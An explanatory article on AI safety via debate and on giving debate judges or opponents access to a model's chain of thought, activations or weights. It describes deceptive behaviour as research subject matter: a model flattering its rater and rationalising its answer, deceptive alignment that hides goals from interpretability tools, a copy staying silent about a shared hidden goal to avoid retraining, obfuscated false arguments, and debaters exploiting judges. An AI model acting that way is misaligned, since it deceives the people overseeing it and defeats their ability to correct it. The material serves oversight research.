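# Debate with access to the debaters' internal reasoning

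## What is AI safety via debate, and what does its judge see?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer truthfully when the people who train them cannot check the answers. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its usual form, claims-only debate, the judge and the opponent see only what a system says. A proposed extension, debate with internal access, would let at least one other party see the reasoning a system went through before it spoke and use it as evidence.

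The method addresses a problem with training on human ratings. Developers of language models commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that score well. A rater doesn't need to be able to do the task. Someone who can't do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. But some answers look good and contain a flaw that the rater misses. A second system could point out the flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether it is real. The first system then needs a chance to reply, and so on. Irving and his colleagues turned this back-and-forth into a game.

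### How the game works

The debaters are AI systems trained with rewards for convincing the judge, who is a human or a weaker model standing in for one. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by going easy on its opponent.

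Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here might side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Each reply addresses the objection most likely to decide the matter, so the debaters never list everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. This keeps the debate short even when the full set of arguments is enormous. A debater who switches answers partway through, say to Hawaii, loses.

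Training works by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go programs did. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, so neither should be much stronger than the other. To save human time, a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask for the opening answer without a debate, since a model that has learned to win should open with an answer that survives attack.

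### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, which is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If this holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy. Training would still have to reach that equilibrium and stay there, and they describe one way it might fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then, without practice, lose the skill of exposing lies, which would let one of them go back to lying and win for a while.

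Geoffrey Irving explained the intuition in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. In his example, a debater claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and its opponent asks for the algorithm. Nobody knows of one, so the debater has to make one up, and the opponent can then narrow the dispute to a piece of algebra that the judge can verify. A lying debater has to keep every new statement consistent with the earlier ones, and its opponent needs to find only one that fails.

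This works only if the judge can follow the steps and will accept the conclusion they lead to. Irving and his co-authors worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether the assumption holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are more skilled than they are at persuasion and deception.

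Experiments with human judges give the assumption some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which may help explain the low initial figure. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Language models benefited less from debate when they acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The debaters had not been trained to debate, so the results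 do not show how they would behave after extensive training to win.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports one encouraging result on this point, from mathematics problems. A model that trained alone against a weaker judge model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When training was a game between a model that gives answers and a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout. However, the experimenters had to constrain the players, because otherwise the critic was liable to start exploiting the judge.

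### What the PSPACE result claims

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. The theory replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can settle only fairly easy problems, the class P. If a debater supplies a solution and H merely checks it, H can settle the problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. Adding an opponent, and then more turns, brings in harder problems still. With debaters alternating, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

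∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second debater replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the debate ends and H decides for the first debater. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

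Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170. The rules require her to split her count, and she says there are 95 below 500 and 75 above. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second, which should be 73. Alice must then split that range, and Bob again picks a half that contains an error. After about ten rounds they disagree over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test, without ever counting the primes. For the primes below a 100-digit number, the debate would take only about 330 rounds, although nobody could check all the numbers one by one.

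Someone still has to know the true count. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no errors. For this reason, Irving and his co-authors call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result shows that weak supervision need not by itself severely limit what a model can learn to answer correctly.

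Later theory has relaxed some of these conditions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation, and the judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could in principle check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other disputes one step. For a computation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The judge can check the step because everyone knows in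 advance what rule it should follow.

The assumption that the judge makes no errors is harder to drop. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters do not know beforehand how the judge will decide. They point out that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also construct cases in which each wrong verdict can cause the learner to make several mistakes, so even a low rate of misjudgement leads to a much higher rate of wrong answers.

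### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the judge then decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels. A search program chose each of the debaters' moves after trying out 10,000 continuations.

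| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, liar not committed to a digit | Honest debater's win rate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did far better than with random pixels, even though half of the pixels it saw came from a debater trying to mislead it. An image of a 5 has more pixels that look like a 5 than pixels that could pass for a 6. Much of the gain depended on requiring the dishonest debater to commit to a digit before play began. Without that rule, it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed, and it won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

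The liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games with commitment, and these wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, since it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and his co-authors suspect this happened because debaters could show only non-black pixels, so the honest debater could not reveal the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. The judge saw only real pixels in these games but still reached the wrong verdict, because the rules excluded the evidence that would have corrected it.

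How far the experiment carries over to language depends heavily on the fact that the pixels were real. A debater chose which pixel to reveal but could not change its value, whereas a debater using words can say something false. OpenAI's companion article for general readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a version for people that combines words with pixels. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and may tell the judge anything they like, including lies, but each may also reveal one genuine pixel. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn, and the dispute narrows until one pixel settles it. Most claims about the picture never need a pixel, because a debater who could disprove a claim by revealing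 one but doesn't has in effect conceded it. The honest side tended to win in informal play at OpenAI.

Irving and colleagues concluded that debate works only if what a debater reveals cannot itself be a lie. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody uncovers the coin.

### Claims and the reasoning behind them

A language model's internal reasoning is whatever it computes or writes to produce a statement, and it takes two forms. The chain of thought is text the model writes for itself before it answers. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, while it processes an input.

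A person can usually read a chain of thought unaided. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models use this text as working memory on hard problems, and that they write it in ordinary language because they first learned to write from human text. Training often rewards only the final answer, so the chain of thought may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. But the chain of thought is an incomplete record, because some of the reasoning that matters may happen only in the model's activations.

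Nobody can read activations in this way. They are long lists of numbers, and a single neuron, one position in such a list, often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To learn anything from activations, a person needs an interpretability tool, a method for finding out what a model's activations or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) represent or do. Some tools turn activations into sentences, but *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cautions that these sentences can be incomplete or wrong.

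An invented example may show why a judge would care about a debater's internal reasoning. A model has to recommend one of two building contractors, A or B, to a person who will also rate its answer. The model has inferred from the person's earlier messages that they prefer A. It picks A for that reason but defends the choice on quality, saying that A's past work has held up well and former clients are satisfied. A second debater argues for B.

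A judge who sees only these claims can learn a lot about the contractors. The opponent may produce a complaint about A's last job, or better references for B, and the judge can check them. If A does good work, the argument for A's quality holds up and the judge correctly accepts it. But the judge does not learn that the quality of A's work played no part in the model's choice. The opponent can allege that the model is flattering the rater, and the model can deny it. The opponent can ask more questions, even of a saved earlier copy of the model (a procedure called cross-examination), but the answers will also be claims.

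Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview that one would like to know why a debater says something as well as what it says. In the contractor case, a judge who could see the chain of thought might find a line in which the model notes the rater's preference and settles on A before comparing the two firms. That line would suggest that the model built its argument about quality to support a decision it had already made, so it may have left out points in B's favour. It would also suggest that the model might recommend a bad contractor to a rater who happened to like one. A could still be the better choice in this case. If the model never wrote down its inference about the rater's preference, the only trace would be in its activations, and the judge would have to trust a tool to read them.

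## What stays hidden from a judge who sees only claims?

In the contractor example, the judge could reach the right verdict about the builder without learning why the model recommended him. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from very capable systems, calls for a higher standard, known as informed oversight. Ideally, the person overseeing a system would understand all the reasons it had for its output.

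The standard matters most when a system knows something that its overseer doesn't. Shah and his colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. One of their examples is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. They use "know" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training, so a system's reasons can include things it never puts into words.

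Claims-only debate can fall short of informed oversight even when both debaters argue well. The winning argument may not be the debater's actual reason for its answer. A debater may also know something it cannot explain briefly, or make an argument with a false step that neither side can find. Access to the debaters' internal reasoning would help with some of these problems much more than others.

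### When the argument is not the reason

Irving said in the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview that a debater's arguments might differ from its reasons for giving the answer, and that "maybe they're sort of rationalizing". This did not trouble him much, because he doubted there is any magic in decision-making and expected that someone with a better way to answer a question could usually explain it to him. He also hoped that once the debaters had brought out all the relevant arguments, the answer would be better than one from simply asking people.

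That hope is about the quality of the answer, which is all that matters for many questions. The hope is less reassuring when the question is about the system itself. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave an example in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. One copy of a model recommends a plan and describes its good consequences. The other copy objects that the first is recommending the plan because it would give the model a lot of power. Barnes said the judge should reject the plan if the critic can substantiate this.

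Suppose a critic claims that a model recommended a plan because the plan gives it control of a bank account. In claims-only debate, the critic can point to the clause that grants control but can't show that the clause is the reason for the recommendation. A debater can just as easily make the same accusation against an honest opponent, so a judge who can't check it should give it little weight.

People can sometimes detect hidden reasons from the outside. Irving mentioned an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. An employer who turned down one of these applicants could have defended the decision by pointing to a real weakness in the résumé. The researchers could detect the bias only because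 they compared responses to otherwise identical applications, whereas a judge reading a single debate has only one case.

Internal access is better suited to this gap than to the others, because the missing information is inside the debater. In the contractor example, the opponent could show the judge the line about the rater's preference, if the model wrote one. But a mismatch between argument and reasoning doesn't prove dishonesty. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) points out that an honest debater may also have to give an argument that doesn't follow its own reasoning. It may have reached the answer through intuitions and shortcuts that the judge has no reason to trust, so it has to build a longer argument without them.

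The judge therefore needs to ask whether the hidden reason has any bearing on whether the answer is right. A physicist who sees an answer at once and works out the derivation afterwards is relying on an intuition that is usually right, while a rater's liking for one builder is a much less reliable guide.

### Cross-examination

Questioning can reveal some of what a debater has in mind. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how they developed a way to do this at OpenAI in 2019. They had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, one side defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

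Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then had the debaters split their arguments into short claims and settle the debate by arguing over one claim. This made evasion harder, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous words.

One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, and it doesn't. The dishonest debater could say it had meant the ice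 alone when the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the honest debater attacked the claim about spilling. The honest debater had to explain this switch to a layperson in a couple of hundred characters, and often failed.

Cross-examination stops a debater from switching between meanings of a term. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask the saved copy a question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. The opponent can also ask several times and, if the answers vary, show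 the judge two that conflict. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

In the theory, this extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, so a solution may be far too long for anyone to read. The original game of Irving and colleagues can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one at a time, using only enough memory to hold one transcript.

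To see what cross-examination adds, suppose a computation runs for 2ⁿ steps (about a trillion when n is 40) and its memory at any moment holds more than the judge could read. A liar gives a false final result and describes the memory at the halfway point only vaguely. The honest debater wants to say which half contains the error, but the liar can fill in the details later to make whichever half the honest debater attacks look correct.

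With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start, for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy answers consistently, its answers determine the whole computation, even though nobody writes it all down. The honest debater can then narrow the dispute to one wrong step that involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the copy answers inconsistently, repeated questions will expose the inconsistency.

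This procedure doesn't require the judge to look inside a debater, but the opponent may have to. Barnes and her co-authors assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, because both are copies of one model. In particular, the honest debater must be able to predict what the saved copy will say. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described the two debaters as also sharing activations. If they do, the procedure already gives the opponent a form of access to the other debater's internals.

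Training with cross-examination may also be unstable. The rules reward a debater for coordinating with other copies of itself while being hard for one copy to predict. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, but the original argument for debate depends on how debaters behave at equilibrium.

Cross-examination also does little about rationalised arguments. It catches answers that change during the debate, but a saved copy of the model in the contractor example could falsely answer every time that it chose A for the quality of A's work.

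### Knowledge with no short explanation

Sometimes a debater has a good reason but can't turn it into an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between working something out step by step, which debate tests, and learning it by generalising from data. In many cases, an expert may be justified in being 90% confident of an answer but unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check in full.

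When choosing puzzles, the OpenAI team tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos showed clearly what happens, but the debaters and experimenters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team stopped using questions of this kind because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater could only say that it had seen the result.

A trained model may often be in this position. Barnes described to Filan a model that relies on a heuristic because it seemed reasonable at the outset and then worked well throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the heuristic in a debate by stating how well it had worked on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge either figure. The challenged half would then be divided again. But an efficient model keeps the heuristic and discards the record of how it performed on each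 example, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers whether such knowledge could always be spelled out in principle. Human judgement and the model's calculation are both computations, and a standard assumption in computer science is that one kind of computation can imitate another with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. A version that people could judge should therefore exist, but it could be much longer. If it needed the square of the model's number of steps, a million-step calculation would become a trillion steps long. The post imagines a case where the human version is as long as the model's entire training data, while the learned heuristic takes very little time to run.

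The problem is likely to be worst where a system understands something better than any person does. Shah and colleagues mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which they say has a far better intuitive understanding of proteins than any human. An oversight method that accepted only what the system could explain to a layperson would lose much of what makes the system useful.

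Internal access could close part of this gap. An interpretability tool might show that a debater relied on a particular heuristic and which features of the question triggered it. That would help the judge if one of those features were plainly irrelevant, such as an applicant's name. The tool wouldn't show that the heuristic is reliable, because the evidence for that was in training examples the model hasn't retained. The judge would have to test the heuristic on new cases with known answers, which may not exist for the hardest questions. A heuristic might also use a concept that people have no word for, and the tool could then only approximate it in a sentence.

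Barnes thought training might help. People may find their own intuitions opaque partly because they have had little need to explain them, while debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly. For intuitions that remain opaque, she and Christiano looked to learning the prior, also called imitative generalisation, which aims to check the general rules a model has learned rather than rely on a debate in each case.

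### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Both debaters may know that an argument's conclusion is wrong without knowing which steps are false, even when every step is in plain words. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The argument is long, and only a few of its steps are false.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has published. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a liar claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. The liar splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody can compute. The liar then splits whichever range the honest debater challenges, and the same problem recurs.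 Narrowing the search to a single number would take about a thousand such choices, so the honest debater has almost no chance of guessing right every time.

The honest debater has its own argument, a proof that the quick test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake and claim not to know where. The judge now has two arguments, each facing an opponent who alleges a flaw but can't locate it. If the judge checks one step of each, the step from the honest argument will be correct, and the step from the dishonest argument almost certainly will be too.

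Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat debate, because the honest debater could point out that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and the liar wants to prove it. The liar picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but neither debater knows which. The liar then defends A with a second such statement, B, and defends "if A, then F" with a third, C. The argument now has four steps, and exactly one of them is false:

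| A is | And | The false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | If B, then A |
| false | B is false | If (if B, then A), then A |
| true | C is true | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| true | C is false | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Each row is equally likely, so the debaters can do no better than guess. Every further round doubles the number of steps, but only one step is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checked one at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw.

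The same approach works in ordinary language. A liar picks a relevant-sounding claim that would have about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then does the same with another claim. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying.

Barnes had run into the problem earlier while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue that one jet would go further by appealing to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong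 but couldn't say where the error was.

This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown in experiments that liars can do this. They had written some such arguments, looked them over, and judged that a practised debater could become good at producing them.

Honest arguments in these debates weren't clearly different from dishonest ones. In two debates that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, less than half of the argument took around 30 claims. Once the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, the largest difference in their confidence was about 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

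They concluded that the earlier theoretical results, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, were too optimistic. With debaters limited to polynomial time, the method can be trusted only for problems in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the problems where a debater could write out a proof and a checker could verify it in a reasonable time. A judge would gain little from debate on these problems, since a debater could hand over the proof.

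### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the most developed reply, changes what happens when nobody can find the flaw by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and how those likelihoods depend on one another, but he doesn't have to find a false one.

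Alice then has to show that Bob's numbers are wrong. She picks a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, Bob estimates those, and the rules compare his new estimates with his old one. This continues for a fixed number of rounds, until human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, Alice's reward in each round is

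a × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is +1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge settled that subclaim immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. In the earlier game Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the flaw, but here Alice can't expect to gain because she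 can't find it either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with a limited amount of extra computation, by choosing probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. Alice's average reward then depends on how often her answers are correct, apart from a small error. Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but its procedure for constructing them needs the true answers, so it can't be run in practice. The hope is that training would find suitable probabilities.

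Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but Bob says one of them is false. He is wrong by only ten percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice wins little in that round for correcting him. Yet together those small errors are enough for him to reject the whole argument.

The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any few subclaims. When all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make the conclusion certainly false. In a proof with a thousand essential steps, a 0.1% doubt about each can do the same.

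Arguments that draw on a lot of independent evidence are more stable. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. To remove the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. A 25% doubt about each favourable study could therefore be just enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. The value of ρ depends on the size of the majority, not on the number of studies.

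Stability also affects how quickly the debaters can learn. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, training needs about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The guaranteed limit on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so the method suits arguments that Alice can break into a few pieces at a time. Even thirty studies in a single round would make that limit enormous.

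When an argument is unstable, the method still protects the judge against false answers, but it may reject true ones. Many of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano worried about were unstable, since one mistake among dozens of claims could invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for less precise ones. That would leave out long chains of informal reasoning, which are too imprecise for a proof checker and too unstable for Bob's estimates.

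The result remains theoretical. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they joined the July 2026 revision as authors.

### Would reading the liar's reasoning expose the flaw?

Internal access can't reveal where the flaw is in an obfuscated argument. The liar doesn't know, so its chain of thought and activations don't contain that information. If the argument depends on which range holds a factor of RSA-2048, for example, an opponent who read all of them would still have to guess the range.

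The liar's internal reasoning might instead show the judge that the liar doesn't believe its own conclusion. In the RSA example, it could include the quick test and its result. A judge who saw this could reject the answer without finding the false step. The judge would then be relying on the debater's belief, with no argument to check, which is sensible only if the belief is well founded and the reading of it is accurate.

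The debater may also have no such belief. The method for building these arguments works just as well for an answer the debater is unsure about. In that case, the reasoning might show only that the debater chose its subclaims to support an assigned answer. An honest debater's reasoning could look much the same, since an honest debater may also have to build an argument for a conclusion it reached another way.

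Internal access helps even less if the debater sincerely believes a false answer. Its opponent is a copy of the same model and probably shares the mistake, so a judge who read either debater's reasoning would find an honest belief in the wrong answer.

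## How would debaters read each other's internal states and point to them?

In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a stronger form of debate in which the debaters could argue about each other's thoughts as well as the question. If one debater, Alice, makes a claim, the other, Bob, could reply that she made it only because of some malicious thought. With good interpretability tools, Bob could find that thought inside Alice and show it to the judge. Irving wanted this because training rewards a debater for winning. A system that learns a great deal about the world in order to win might also pick up goals of its own, and its arguments might not reveal them.

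As Irving said, a bare claim about someone's thoughts isn't falsifiable, so Bob needs to point to something the judge can check. A pointer is a debater's reference to a specific part of the other's internal reasoning, together with a claim about what it shows.

A pointer also saves the judge time. Irving gave the example of two debaters who each write a book and then debate which book is better. If one has buried a malicious argument in 300 pages, the other need only point to that passage. The judge reads very little, but each debater has a reason to write well throughout, since its opponent could pick any page. A debater could point to one line of its opponent's long chain of thought in the same way.

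The comparison is weaker for activations, because a judge can read a page of a book but not a list of numbers. Irving also expected an advanced system to have advanced thoughts, and people might need something like debate just to describe them or point at them meaningfully. He said in 2019 that nobody had yet combined interpretability with methods such as debate, and that this would have to happen at some point.

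### Hubinger's proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training scheme called "AI safety via debate with transparency tools". "Transparency tools" is Hubinger's term for interpretability tools. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He warns that he chose which version of each proposal to analyse, so its inventors might describe it differently.

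Developers train a model, Alice, to win debates against a copy of itself, Bob, before a human judge. They add cross-examination, give the debaters interpretability tools and reward them for using these to find deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in each other. The system keeps earlier copies of the debaters for cross-examination, so Alice can inspect Bob as he was at any earlier point in the debate. She can win by showing the judge evidence of "problematic cognition".

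Hubinger doesn't specify what this evidence would look like. In the contractor example, Alice might recommend A and praise the quality of A's work. The system saves a copy of her from that moment. Bob runs a tool on the copy and finds that her activations represented the rater's liking for A just before she chose. He tells the judge where he looked, which tool he used and what he thinks the result means.

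Alice can reply that her activations represented the preference because she had read the rater's messages, but that she chose A for its quality. This is a fair reply, since a model can represent a fact without acting on it. Bob might then run the saved copy again with the rater's preference removed from the messages. If the copy recommends B, he has much better evidence that the preference mattered. The résumé study made the same kind of comparison, and a saved copy would let a debater make it within a single debate. Bob doesn't need a tool to run the copy again, but he could use the tool to find which of the many facts in the messages to remove.

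### Outer and inner alignment

Two of the tests that Hubinger applies to each proposal concern safety. The outer alignment test is whether people would like a model that pursued its training goal, which here is to win debates. The inner alignment test is whether training will produce a model that pursues that goal. A model might instead learn some other goal and still do well in training.

Debate passes the outer test if honest and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win. Hubinger calls this a very open question that depends on what is asked, who judges and how long the debate lasts. Some true answers might lose because they have more parts to attack. He suggests cross-examination could help with this, but doesn't use the tools in this part of his argument.

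A model that flatters its rater may be doing what its training rewarded. In a debate, if an opponent can reliably expose flattery and judges punish it, flattery stops being a good way to win.

Hubinger mainly wants the tools for inner alignment, and especially for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. Such a model could argue honestly throughout training, so a judge who saw only its arguments would notice nothing wrong. In discussing another of the 11 proposals, Hubinger doubts that people could catch deception by inspecting a model after training, because a deceptive model might try to trick the tools. He thinks the checks probably have to take place during training, to keep deception from developing. Debate with transparency tools allows such checks in every training debate.

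The inspector should be about as capable as the model it inspects, but that may not be enough. Hubinger notes elsewhere in the paper that a deceptive model might be able to hide even from a stronger overseer, depending on the tools.

The inspector's own goals also affect what she reports. If Bob secretly wants something beyond winning, Alice probably wants it too, since she is his copy. Exposing him would win her the debate, but it could also lead the developers to retrain the model she and Bob share. If she cares enough about the hidden goal, she will say nothing and accept the loss.

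*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a more recent plan from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead relies for inner alignment on online training, which continues while the system is in use. The team claims that this, together with outer alignment, is sufficient only in low-stakes contexts, where no single mistake does great harm. The plan therefore doesn't cover a model that behaves well until it gets one high-stakes opportunity, the kind Hubinger hoped the tools would catch.

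### Who reads, and what they read

Hubinger's scheme is one of several possible forms of internal access. The opponent, the judge or both could read a debater's chain of thought, activations or weights. The table applies each combination to the contractor example.

| Who reads | Chain of thought | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent only | It finds the line about the rater's preference and knows what to attack, but the judge can't see the line. | It may detect the preference even if the model never wrote it down, but the judge has only its word for this. | It may find a general tendency to flatter, which it shares. |
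| Judge only | The judge may find the line, given time to read everything. | The judge needs a tool and has to work out where to use it. | The judge may learn that the model tends to flatter, but not whether it did so here. |
| Both | The opponent points to the line and the judge reads it in context. | The opponent says where to look, and the judge sees what the tool reports. | The opponent can point to the tendency, but this counts against both debaters. |

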